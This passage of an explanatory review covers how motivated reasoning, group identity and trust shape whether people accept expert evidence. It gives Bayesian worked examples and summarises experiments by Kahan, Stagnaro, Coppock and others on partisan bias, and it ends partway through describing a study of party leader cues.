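# How emotion and group identity affect whether people accept knowledge from experts and machines

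## How evidence, goals and group membership bear on belief

People often keep believing something after a well-informed source has given them good evidence against it. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have studied this resistance for decades, mostly towards human experts such as doctors, scientific academies and government agencies. Since language models came into wide use, researchers have also studied resistance to evidence from machines. One explanation is that people protect the beliefs that mark them as members of a group. Another is that they weigh evidence sensibly, but in light of what they already know and whom they already trust. A third is that emotion determines whether they take in the evidence at all. Comparing these explanations requires a few common terms and a little arithmetic.

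The resistance matters because most of what anyone knows comes from other people, so a person who rejects a reliable source loses knowledge that they cannot regain alone. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, though he has the evidence for neither. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one ordinary belief, but not for all of them, and he doubts he could do it for relativity because he lacks the mathematics to read the relevant papers. Checking up on the experts does not help much, because a layperson can usually do so only by asking other experts. Hardwig concludes that someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred.

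The argument applies to reliable sources, and laypeople cannot always tell which those are. Hardwig grants that they can spot only the more obvious quacks, and he leaves open what a patient should do when doctors disagree. So whether someone is at fault for rejecting an expert depends on how good the expert is and what information the person had.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two goals in reasoning, and most later work builds on this distinction. An accuracy goal is the aim of reaching a true belief, whatever it turns out to be. A directional goal is the aim, often unconscious, of reaching a particular conclusion. A patient waiting for a test result usually has both, because they want to know whether they are ill and hope the answer is no. A recent review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt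 and Altenmüller, 2025), treats the strength of each goal as a separate quantity, so both can be strong or both weak in the same person. Kunda used "motivated reasoning" for reasoning with either goal, but most authors now use it only when the directional goal dominates and shapes how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence.

In Kunda's account, people cannot believe whatever they like, a limit that popular versions tend to drop. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they adopt the conclusion they want only if they succeed, or in Kunda's words "only to the extent that reason permits". The bias lies in how they gather material for the case. A student who wants to expect good grades recalls more past successes than failures, perhaps adds a theory about why their temperament suits academic work, and finds the result convincing. The student does not notice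 that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted a different conclusion.

One study that Kunda reviews suggests how far goals can shift beliefs. When experimenters led people to think that extraversion was an advantage, both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted than when experimenters had praised introversion. But the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did in every condition, because what people already knew about themselves limited the shift.

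Kunda suggested that a wish may influence a search through memory only by determining which question a person asks. Someone who hopes that a claim is true asks "Is it true?", and ordinary thinking then favours the claim because people who test a hypothesis tend to look for instances that fit it. Kunda recognised that someone who merely expects the claim to be true would ask the same question and find the same instances. Wanting and expecting may therefore involve the same mental processes. Kunda conceded that prior beliefs could account for many of the individual findings, but judged that they could not account for all of them.

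People with a stronger accuracy goal think harder and show less of several common biases. Experimenters can create such a goal by making mistakes matter more without making any answer more attractive, for example by telling people in advance that they will have to justify their judgments. But effort helps only people who have a better method available. Kunda suspected that it could increase bias in people who also have a directional goal, because thinking harder would help them find better excuses for the conclusion they want. Nobody had seriously tested that idea as of 1990. Later studies that Hutmacher and colleagues review found that incentives and reminders to be accurate can reduce motivated reasoning, at least to a degree.

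### Bayes' rule and the weight of evidence

To say that a goal has distorted someone's reasoning, one needs a standard for what undistorted reasoning would look like. The usual choice is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that tells a person how far to change a belief when evidence arrives. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use it in its odds form:

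odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It measures how much weight the evidence should get. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a person thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An expert body then affirms the claim. The person thinks the body would do this with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125, which is a probability of about 53%. A person who follows the rule would therefore end up thinking the claim only slightly more likely than not after this one statement.

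Bayes' rule specifies how to combine probabilities but not where they come from. For this reason, the political scientist Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book on persuasion experiments in the United States, is sceptical of treating Bayesian reasoning as an ideal. In a draft chapter, Coppock imagines climate sceptics who think a report would announce warming with probability 0.99 if climate change were real and 0.98 if it were not. The report raises their belief in climate change from 1% to 1.01%. They have followed the rule perfectly but learned almost nothing, because they trust the report's writers so little.

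Someone who follows the rule cannot expect the evidence, on balance, to move them towards the side they favour. Before the expert body speaks, the person in the example should expect it to affirm the claim with probability 0.34 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2). If it affirms, their belief rises to 53%; if it does not, their belief falls to about 3%. Weighted by probability, these average to 20%, which is where the person started. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst points out that under standard Bayesian assumptions predictable polarisation is therefore irrational, whatever people believe or trust beforehand. Dorst rejects those assumptions and thinks such polarisation can be rational.

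### Where a directional goal can enter

*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) places directional goals within this framework. A directional goal can affect how a person searches for evidence, how much weight they give it, and what counterarguments they produce.

Goals can first affect which evidence a person looks for. The person at 20% would prefer the claim to be false, so they leave the expert statement unread and visit a website that they expect to deny it. If they give the denial a likelihood ratio of 0.5, their belief falls to about 11%. The multiplication is correct, but the ratio should have been close to 1, because a site chosen because it would deny the claim in any case provides very little evidence. In Druckman and McGrath's version, the person draws information from a distribution centred on what they already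 believe instead of on the true state of the world, so the average item confirms the belief. Searches of memory can be biased in the same way, although the evidence for this is weaker. A meta-analysis that Hutmacher and colleagues cite found that people remember agreeable information better, but the effect was small and varied considerably between studies. One reason may be that remembering an opponent's argument is useful to someone who plans to rebut it.

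A directional goal can also change how much weight a person gives to the evidence they do read. Suppose the person reads the expert statement and decides that the body would probably have affirmed the claim even if it were false. They change only the probability of an affirmation if the claim is false, raising it from 0.2 to 0.85. The ratio shrinks to 0.9 / 0.85, or about 1.06, and belief ends near 21%. A dispassionate observer might accept the reason for the change ("they would say that"), so it is the sort of justification that Kunda's limit requires, and it takes very little effort to produce. The change is directional because the person would not have made it if the body had denied the claim, though from the outside the result looks the same as ordinary distrust.

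Counterarguments work differently because they can push belief below its starting point. Suppose the person accepts the full ratio of 4.5 but then thinks of several objections, each of which acts as new evidence with a ratio below 1. If the objections have a combined ratio of 0.15, the overall ratio is 4.5 × 0.15 = 0.675, and belief drops from 20% to about 14%. Belief falls below 20% only if the objections' combined ratio is below about 0.22. But if the person has already discounted the expert statement to a ratio of 1.06, much weaker objections, with a combined ratio of about 0.94, are enough to cancel it. On these numbers, evidence should be more likely to harden a belief when it comes from a source the person has already discounted.

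### Polarisation, backfire and parallel updating

The table adds a believer, who starts at 60%, to the doubter, who starts at 20%. Both see the same expert affirmation. The believer gives it the full ratio of 4.5 in every row except the second, where both people discount it to 1.06.

| Pattern | Doubter | Believer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel updating | 20% → 53% | 60% → 87% | 40 → 34 |
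| Failure to move | 20% → 21% | 60% → 61% | 40 → 40 |
| Polarisation without backfire | 20% → 21% | 60% → 87% | 40 → 66 |
| Polarisation with backfire | 20% → 14% | 60% → 87% | 40 → 73 |

Belief polarisation means that two people or groups move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Jern and colleagues use the term more strictly, for cases in which people with opposed beliefs both become surer of them. They classify cases by multiplying one person's change in belief by the other's. A negative product means that the two moved in opposite directions, as in the last row. The third row does not meet that test because both people moved up, even though the gap between them grew by 26 points. If a survey finds a widening gap, the gap alone does not show whether anyone moved against the evidence.

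Backfire occurs when a single person comes to believe a claim more strongly after seeing evidence against it. The doubter in the last row went from 80% to 86% confident that the experts' claim was false. This is a much stronger result than no change in belief, and the two call for different remedies. A communicator who fails to change people's beliefs has wasted some effort, but would have done better to stay silent if the evidence backfires.

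In parallel updating, opposed groups move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them remains. Jern and colleagues use the term for any movement in the same direction. Coppock adds the requirement of similar amounts and says that real shifts are small, around five percentage points for an opinion article or a video. The shifts in the table are much larger. The gap in the first row narrows slightly in percentage points because the believer has less room to rise, but the believer's odds are six times the doubter's both before and after. Two people can therefore learn the same amount from an expert and still disagree, so a lasting disagreement is poor evidence that either of them ignored what they read.

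### Group identity

A person has a group identity when membership of a group, such as a party, a faith or a profession, is part of how they see themselves. An opinion is a belief or attitude about one matter. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss this contrast using the terms "attitude roots" and "surface attitudes". "I am a liberal" is an attitude root, and the view that migration does a society more good than harm is a surface attitude. A single root can help explain a person's views on guns, the death penalty and the climate, which would otherwise seem unrelated.

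However, identity and opinion do not always go together. Some conservatives strongly favour climate policy, so their political identity is a poor guide to which evidence they would like to reject. The links also vary between countries. Gun regulation divides the parties in the United States but is a minor topic in many other countries. An experimenter who records only a participant's party has to guess their opinion, while recording only the opinion leaves it unclear whether a group influenced it.

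Identity protection is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep the beliefs that mark a person as a member of a group. Much motivated reasoning has no such goal. In one of Kunda's studies, women who drank a lot of caffeine had reason to dislike an article on its dangers to women, and they were less convinced by it than other women were. No party or church had a position on the matter. In identity protection, the content of the belief may hardly affect the person, but giving it up could lose them their place among people who share it.

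Coppock separates persuasive information, which is facts and arguments that favour one side, from group cues, which are information about who supports what. News that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support for it among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. The expert affirmation in the 20% example is persuasive information. If the announcement also named the party that welcomed it, a participant could be responding to the evidence, the party, or both.

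Group membership can also change people's beliefs without any wish to reach a particular conclusion. Members of different groups read different news, so they start from different odds, and they trust different institutions, so they apply different likelihood ratios to the same statement. These differences alone are not identity protection, which requires that the person would have given the same statement from the same institution a different weight if their own group had been on the other side.

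## The view that people defend their group's beliefs

People tend to read an argument more slowly, and find more wrong with it, when they dislike its conclusion. Taber and Lodge measured this in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), which reports two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The students read arguments about affirmative action and gun control taken from the publications of political parties and campaign groups. Later defenders of the view that people protect their group identity built on these results.

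Each student first answered questions about their own attitudes. For one of the two topics, a computer then listed sixteen arguments by source only, such as the National Rifle Association or the Democratic Party, and the student chose eight to open. For the other topic, each student rated the strength of four arguments for each side while the computer timed them. Taber and Lodge asked the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Such instructions make people try harder to be accurate, so any remaining bias appeared despite an effort to prevent it.

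On average, students spent only a second or two longer on unwelcome arguments than on welcome ones. But students with strong attitudes, and those who knew a lot about politics, spent about four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25% to 50%. When students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts, unwelcome arguments prompted more thoughts than welcome ones, and nearly all of these were attacks on the argument. Politically knowledgeable students also opened mostly arguments from sympathetic sources, which made up 70% to 75% of their choices. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, opened about six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

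Taber and Lodge gave students a seventeen-question quiz about politics and compared the top third of scorers with the bottom third. The bottom third generally showed much less bias. The researchers' explanation is that students who know more facts can think of more objections. This fits Kunda's suspicion that thinking hard could increase bias in people who want to reach a particular conclusion. However, most of these comparisons involved only about twenty students per group.

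Taber and Lodge also accept that some of this behaviour may be reasonable. Someone who has thought about gun control for years may be right to trust their own conclusion over a leaflet from an opposing campaign. The experiments sorted students by their opinions, so they are better evidence that people defend their opinions than that people defend their groups.

### Kahan's model

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposes in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (2016) that on some questions, the likelihood ratio a person gives to evidence depends on whether the evidence fits their group's position. The doubter in the earlier example cut the ratio of an expert statement from 4.5 to 1.06. In Kahan's model, the same doubter would have left it at 4.5 if the statement had supported their group's beliefs.

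Kahan distinguishes defending a group's beliefs from confirmation bias, in which how a person weighs new evidence depends on what they already believe. The two are hard to tell apart because most people already believe what their group believes. Kahan's preferred test therefore keeps the evidence the same and changes only which group's position it seems to support.

The model applies to few questions. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) point out in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, and that people at every level of scientific understanding usually accept the best evidence on such matters. They expect people to protect their group identity only where a factual belief has become a sign of membership, as beliefs about climate change have in the United States.

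Kahan thinks that identity protection is rational for the individual. Suppose a man in a conservative town has read a lot about the climate and is close to accepting that human activity is warming the planet. His belief makes no difference to the climate, because one person's driving, shopping and voting have too little effect. But his friends and customers may treat the new belief as a sign that he has changed sides, and he could lose their trust or even his living. He is therefore better off weighing the evidence in a way that preserves the local belief. A woman in a liberal town has the same reason to keep the opposite belief.

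When everyone reasons this way, society is slow to agree on facts it needs to protect itself. Kahan calls this the "tragedy of the science communication commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each of them gains by adding another animal. No individual can solve the problem by becoming more open to evidence, because they would face the full social consequences of dissent and public policy would stay the same.

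One gap in the argument is that a person could keep their friends by repeating the group's position while privately believing the evidence. Kahan replies that sincere beliefs reliably lead people to act in ways that show their commitments, and that others judge their character by these actions. This is plausible for someone whose friends talk about politics all the time, but less so for someone whose friends never ask about their views.

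The argument also depends on errors having little consequence, and Kahan accepts that they matter more in other roles. Parents need to be right about their children's health, and professionals about their work. In one experiment that Kahan describes, researchers gave people ambiguous statutes to interpret and varied the facts to invite a partisan reading. Members of the public and law students gave partisan readings, while judges and practising lawyers did not. Kahan suggests that professional training protects people from this bias within their own field, though probably not outside it.

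In *The Partisan Brain*, the psychologists Van Bavel and Pereira (2018) describe belief more generally as the outcome of competing goals. People want accurate beliefs, but they also want to belong, have status and uphold their moral values, and a party can serve all those other goals. Party loyalty distorts belief when the goals it serves matter more to the person than accuracy. So the same person could be biased about the national debt but careful about their own mortgage, and making accuracy more valuable, for example by paying people for correct answers, should reduce the bias.

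Kahan's argument predicts that the best reasoners on each side should be the furthest apart, because people who use reasoning to protect their standing in their group should do so more effectively if they reason well. If biased beliefs came from careless thinking, careful thinkers should instead be less biased. In surveys, Americans who score highest on tests of reasoning disagree most about climate change and gun control, which fits Kahan's prediction. Surveys cannot establish the cause, though, because people with high scores may simply know their party's position better.

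### Judging a reasoning test

In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) looked for the cause in an experiment with 1,750 American adults. The participants first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the two would cost $1.20. Only 13% of the participants gave the correct answer, 5 cents.

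Kahan then told all the participants that psychologists regard the test as a measure of how reflective and open-minded a person is. He told one group nothing more. He told a second group that people who accept climate change had scored higher in a recent study, and a third that people who reject it had scored higher. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 6, that the test was good evidence of open-mindedness.

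| What participants heard | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate views | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| People who accept climate change score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who reject climate change score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Left-leaning and right-leaning participants agreed about the test until they heard which side had done better on it. Left-leaning participants then rated it about 0.9 points higher when their side had done better than when it had done worse, and right-leaning participants rated it about 0.75 points higher. The gap between 0.9 and 0.75 was small enough to be due to chance. Among right-leaning participants, nearly all of the 0.75-point difference came from lower ratings after they heard that their side had done worse.

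The results gave less support to the prediction about ability. When participants heard that climate sceptics scored higher, those with two correct answers split sharply along political lines, while those with none hardly split. When participants heard that sceptics scored lower, the political split was about as large among high scorers as among low scorers. Kahan later described the effect as growing with test scores, but it grew in only one of the two conditions.

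This is good evidence that people judge a test by its results, but weaker evidence that they do so to protect a group. Someone who believes that climate sceptics are closed-minded has a reason to doubt any test on which they score as open-minded, just as they would doubt a thermometer that read higher in ice than in steam. A person who cared only about the truth might therefore give the same ratings.

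### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

Kahan and colleagues ran the best-known test of the prediction about ability in 2013, with 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy (skill with numbers and a disposition to use it), then asked them to read a small table of results. Some participants saw results from a trial of a new skin cream, while others saw a comparison of cities that had and had not banned concealed handguns. The worked example below uses the counts from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*.

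| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75 / 298 = 25% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 21 / 128 = 16% |

The participants saw the four counts but not the last column. They had to decide whether cities with a ban were more likely than cities without one to have a fall in crime or a rise. The correct answer is a fall, because crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and in only 16% of the others.

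Two shortcuts give the wrong answer. One is to look only at the top row, where crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75. The other is to look only at the first column, where crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and 107 without one, and ignore that the table contains more than twice as many cities with a ban. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would fail. For half of the participants, they swapped the column headings, which made a rise the correct answer and a fall the answer the shortcuts suggest.

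Kahan and colleagues expected people to stop thinking when they reached an answer they liked. A conservative who looks quickly at the table above concludes that bans increase crime, welcomes that result, and has no reason to check it. A liberal dislikes the result and looks again, but only a numerate liberal works out the proportions and finds the correct answer. When the headings are swapped, the liberal stops early and the numerate conservative works out the proportions. Numeracy should therefore help people mainly when the correct answer suits their politics.

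The results fitted this account. In the skin-cream version, numerate participants did better and politics made no difference. In the gun version, highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics than when it did not. For less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. When the correct answer suited their politics, numeracy raised the chance of getting it by 21 points for conservatives and 32 points for liberals. When it did not, the gains were 3 and 11 points, neither clearly different from zero.

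But the main estimate was imprecise. The two gaps differed by 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as small as 4. Unexpectedly, politically moderate participants did about 26 points better when the correct answer was that bans increase crime. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people, whatever their politics, already expected a ban to fail. If so, prior expectations affected answers about as much as politics affected the answers of less numerate participants.

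Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the numeracy finding. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count six independent teams that failed to reproduce it, three that found mixed results, and one, in Australia, that succeeded. They place Persson and colleagues (2021), who fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, among the mixed results, but *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists them among the failures. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), one of the teams that failed to reproduce the finding, still found a political bias. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, they report that people read data more accurately when the correct answer suited their politics, but that numerate people were more accurate whether it suited them or not.

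Kahan and Peters replied that some of these experiments used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, similarly questioned whether an early failed replication was convincing. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original authors had confirmed that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and added four topics to gun control: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

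Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited people's politics. On gun control, the original topic, less numerate people were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while more numerate people were only about 2 points more accurate, although this difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. The strongest test so far therefore did not support the claim that numerate people are more biased.

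Politics still had a smaller effect. Across the five topics, people were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their political identity. The effect was still 8.1 points after Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what people already believed about the particular policy. This is better evidence for identity protection than the original experiment provided, because it partly separates the group's position from the person's own belief. Survey questions may still miss some of what a person believes.

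The effect also does not appear on every political topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans. One possible reason, based on Kahan's argument, is that an error about a vaccine can harm the person who makes it. But the same reason could be given for many topics after the fact, and a null result cannot confirm it.

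The failed replications matter for Kahan's theory because its prediction about ability set it apart from the ordinary view that bias comes from poor thinking. They matter less for Taber and Lodge, who measured political knowledge instead of numeracy. Knowing a lot about politics could still help people argue against unwelcome evidence even if skill with numbers does not.

### Party supporters as press secretaries

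In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2023) defends the view differently, by asking which theory best explains the evidence as a whole. He accepts the critics' main complaint about the experiments. Party supporters usually already believe the conclusions they are supposed to want, so most experiments cannot separate the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of already believing it. Better experiments would help, but Williams doubts that any could rule out every alternative explanation, because a determined critic can always attribute some further belief to the participants.

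Any theory that people defend their group's beliefs has to explain what they gain by being wrong. Williams rejects a traditional answer, that flattering beliefs about one's group feel good. One of Williams's reasons is that natural selection does not favor good feelings for their own sake. Another is that party supporters hold many beliefs that make them miserable, such as that crime is out of control or that their opponents are about to ruin the country.

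Williams answers that people gain by advancing their side's interests. They treat a party as a coalition whose power and status they want to increase, which gives them a reason to argue for it. Like unpaid press secretaries, they look for whatever makes their side look good and the other side look bad, but they do it unconsciously and believe the result. Williams draws on the psychologist William von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who argue that people persuade others more easily once they have persuaded themselves. Like Kahan, Williams thinks that a false political belief usually does very little harm to the person who holds it, so even a modest benefit from advocacy could outweigh that harm.

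Kahan thinks people defend their group's beliefs to protect their own place in the group, while Williams thinks they do it to promote the group against its rivals. Williams's view explains why alarming beliefs can be attractive, since the belief that crime is rising may frighten a party's supporters but still help the party if it promises to fight crime. It also explains why people often accept evidence. Party supporters, like press secretaries, persuade nobody by denying obvious facts, so Williams expects them to concede clear facts and then argue about what those facts mean. During the Iraq war, for example, Democrats and Republicans in one study came to agree on the number of American casualties and that nobody had found weapons of mass destruction, but they disagreed about whether the number was high and why nobody had found any weapons.

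Some of the best evidence for the mechanism comes from experiments outside party politics. When researchers randomly assigned people to argue for a conclusion in which they had no previous stake, those people's beliefs quickly shifted towards it. Because the assignment was random, differences in prior belief cannot explain the shift. The experiments show that having to argue for a side can bias belief, but not that ordinary voters often argue for a side. Williams limits the theory mainly to citizens who are highly engaged in politics.

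Williams argues that the direction of partisan beliefs is also hard to explain without appealing to motives. Differences in information and trust can explain why the two parties' supporters believe different things, but they do not so easily explain why supporters tend to believe what flatters their own party. One reply is that supporters trust media that slant the news in their party's favour. Williams finds it odd that people who only wanted the truth would trust such obviously slanted sources. But the slant may be much less obvious to someone who already shares the source's assumptions.

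Good advocates study the other side's case, but party supporters sometimes avoid hearing it, and Williams acknowledges that this fits the theory badly. He suggests that these supporters may be signalling loyalty, or that they prefer to learn about opposing arguments from friendly sources who have already rebutted them. The theory is also consistent with people either accepting unwelcome evidence or explaining it away, so it is hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which facts supporters will concede.

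### Whether left and right are equally biased

Neither Kahan nor Williams gives a reason to expect more bias on one political side than the other, since both sides have groups to please and parties to promote. The psychologist John Jost and colleagues have argued since 2003 that conservatives are more prone to bias. They rely largely on surveys in which conservatives report less openness to experience and less enjoyment of complex thinking.

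Kahan objects that people are poor judges of their own reasoning and prefers tests that measure performance. In the reasoning-test experiment, he found no reliable difference between the scores of liberals and conservatives, and Republicans scored slightly higher than Democrats. But these scores do not measure bias directly, and the failure of the numeracy finding makes it even less clear how they relate to bias.

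Williams reports that Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined the results of fifty-one experiments, with over 18,000 participants, in a meta-analysis. In each experiment, people judged information that came in two versions, which were as similar as possible except that one favoured their political side and the other challenged it. They found strong evidence of bias among both Democrats and Republicans. Guay and Johnston (2022) also found "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis" in a later study, which Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues re-examined.

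Baron and Jost (2019) replied that such experiments do not measure motivated bias, because the results may be "purely a case of beliefs affecting beliefs", with no wish involved. If they are right, equal scores do not show that the two sides are equally motivated. Equal scores would not show that the sides are equally unreasonable either, because resisting new evidence is more reasonable when the existing belief is well supported. The experiments are therefore better evidence that both sides favour congenial information than that they do so for the same reasons or with equal justification.

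## The view that people follow what they know and whom they trust

The doubter who started at 20% can end up at 21% without wishing to reject anything. Suppose this person decided long ago that the expert body affirms claims of this kind almost regardless of the facts, with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. The doubter in the earlier example arrived at the same numbers because the statement was unwelcome, while this one settled on them before knowing what the statement would be. Someone who measures only the beliefs before and after the statement cannot distinguish these two cases.

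Distrust can even lower belief in a claim, because speakers are more likely to make some claims when they are false. A company that rarely comments on its products may announce that one of them is safe mainly when something has gone wrong with it. If the doubter thinks the expert body would affirm the claim with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false, the ratio is 0.625 and belief falls from 20% to about 14%. The doubter reached the same figure earlier by thinking of objections. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) treats this kind of suspicion as a normal part of understanding language, since listeners who know that a speaker is trying to persuade them should allow for it. But a ratio of 0.625 requires strong suspicion. Most people who distrust an expert body probably think its statements are uninformative, not that they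 are evidence for the opposite.

### Why motive and distrust produce the same data

Druckman and McGrath argue that most evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change fits distrust equally well. In their account, a person with an accuracy goal may judge a report using any of their other beliefs, including a low opinion of scientists, but may not discount it because it contradicts the belief in question. A person with a directional goal discounts it for that reason. Either way, the person discounts the report and keeps their opinion.

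In one experiment, researchers gave Americans a consensus message about climate change, a statement of how many experts agree. The message increased belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about politics or science, but not among Republicans who knew a lot. Perhaps the knowledgeable Republicans were better at defending what they wanted to believe. They may also have heard more criticism of climate scientists and so had less confidence in what those scientists agreed on. Both explanations predict this result, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

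Druckman and McGrath think researchers often miss the second explanation because they rely on their own view of which sources are credible. When participants reject a source that the researcher trusts, the researcher concludes that they were not trying to find the truth. But credibility is the audience's judgment of how knowledgeable and honest a source is, and audiences have different information about the same source. When a scientific finding implies a new regulation, opponents of the regulation have a reason to portray the scientists as chasing funding, while supporters have a reason to portray them as neutral. People who hear mostly one of these portrayals can end up with very different opinions of the scientists from people who hear mostly the other.

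The two explanations call for different remedies. If the audience has a directional goal, the communicator has to change that goal or present the evidence in a way that does not threaten it. If the problem is distrust, the communicator has to find a source the audience already believes, which may be a religious leader instead of a scientist. Neither remedy guarantees true beliefs, because people who readily accept evidence also accept bad evidence. In another study that Druckman and McGrath describe, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change.

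Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, extend the criticism to randomised experiments, which should in principle separate causes. Random assignment isolates the effect of a motive only if the experimenter changes the motive and nothing else. In one common design, used in Kahan's experiments with the reasoning test and the gun-control table, participants judge the same study with either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. Changing the conclusion also changes how well the study fits what participants already believe. In another design, participants judge the same policy with the support of either their own party or the other one, which also changes how far they trust the endorsement.

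Prior belief alone can lead someone to judge identical methods differently. Suppose the doubter thinks that the claim is 20% likely to be true and that half of all studies are sound. Sound studies reach the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a study that affirms the claim has a 34% chance of being sound, while a study with identical methods that denies it has a 60% chance. An experimenter would record a clear bias in favour of the study that agrees with the doubter, although the doubter has no stake in the answer. Scientists reason in a similar way when they ask for more evidence from a study that contradicts a well-established result.

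The doubter in this example thinks the unwelcome study is probably unsound, but their belief in the claim still rises from 20% to 37%, because the study might be sound. A person can therefore give a study a poor rating and still be persuaded by it, so ratings alone are a poor measure of whether people resist evidence.

Prior belief can also interfere with reasoning in a less defensible way. People are more likely to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and Williams notes that this happens even with politically neutral conclusions such as "Roses are living things". This tendency could explain some of the errors people made with the gun-control table, but probably not all of them, since Stagnaro and colleagues found that most of the political effect remained after they accounted for what people believed about each policy.

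### Parallel updating

In experiments on dozens of policy issues, people who read an argument shifted slightly towards it, whatever their party, age, race or education. According to Coppock, the same argument rarely moves supporters and opponents of a policy in different directions, or moves only the supporters. We would expect one of those results if people distorted unwelcome evidence enough to protect their opinions.

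In one experiment, Coppock and two colleagues randomly assigned some people to read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul. The article proposed replacing the American income tax with a single rate of 14.5%. Everyone then rated their support for a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Sample | Rise among Republicans | Rise among Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 860 workers from an online labour market | 1.13 | 0.54 |
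| 518 policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Democrats moved towards a Republican senator's proposal in both samples, though the shift among Democratic professionals was small enough that it could be due to chance. Republicans moved about twice as far. Coppock treats the difference as minor because both groups moved in the same direction. An advocate of identity protection could reply that a directional goal halved the article's effect on Democrats. The article also identified its author as a Republican, so Republicans may have been responding partly to the author's party.

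Opinion polls sometimes show the same pattern over longer periods. In April 1998, 32% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans believed that President Clinton had had an affair with Monica Lewinsky. By the end of July, both figures had risen by 14 points. Support for same-sex marriage also rose between 2001 and 2019 in all twenty-five groups that the Pew Research Center tracked, by 28 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. Abortion is a clear exception, as Democrats and Republicans held almost identical views on it in the 1970s and 1980s and have moved apart since. Coppock suggests that the public may have heard mostly arguments about same-sex marriage, but on abortion mostly news of each party's position. Polls cannot confirm this, partly because people also change parties.

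Five political scientists discussed the book in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). Andrew Little argued that motivated reasoning usually weakens the effect of information without reversing it, so the absence of backfire is poor evidence against motivated reasoning. Little added that motivated reasoning may explain why opposed groups do not converge. James Druckman pointed out that Coppock did not measure or change people's motives, or study how they search for information. John Sides asked how often people outside an experiment hear an argument without also learning which party supports it.

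Little's objection is strong. Parallel updating rules out a directional goal powerful enough to cancel or reverse the effect of ordinary arguments, but it is compatible with a weaker one that makes people on both sides learn less than they should. To detect this weaker goal, a researcher would need to know how far an argument should move someone, and there is no agreed standard for opinions about policy.

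### Arguments against a party leader's position

A 2021 experiment answers part of Sides's question. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) studied more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and reported the results in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Participants gave their opinions on several of 24 policy issues. Before each answer, they saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither.

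On one issue, Trump voters read that the CIA had concluded that waterboarding and similar techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. Some also learned that Trump supported waterboarding. If loyalty leads people to discount evidence, the argument should have had less effect on those who knew Trump disagreed with it.

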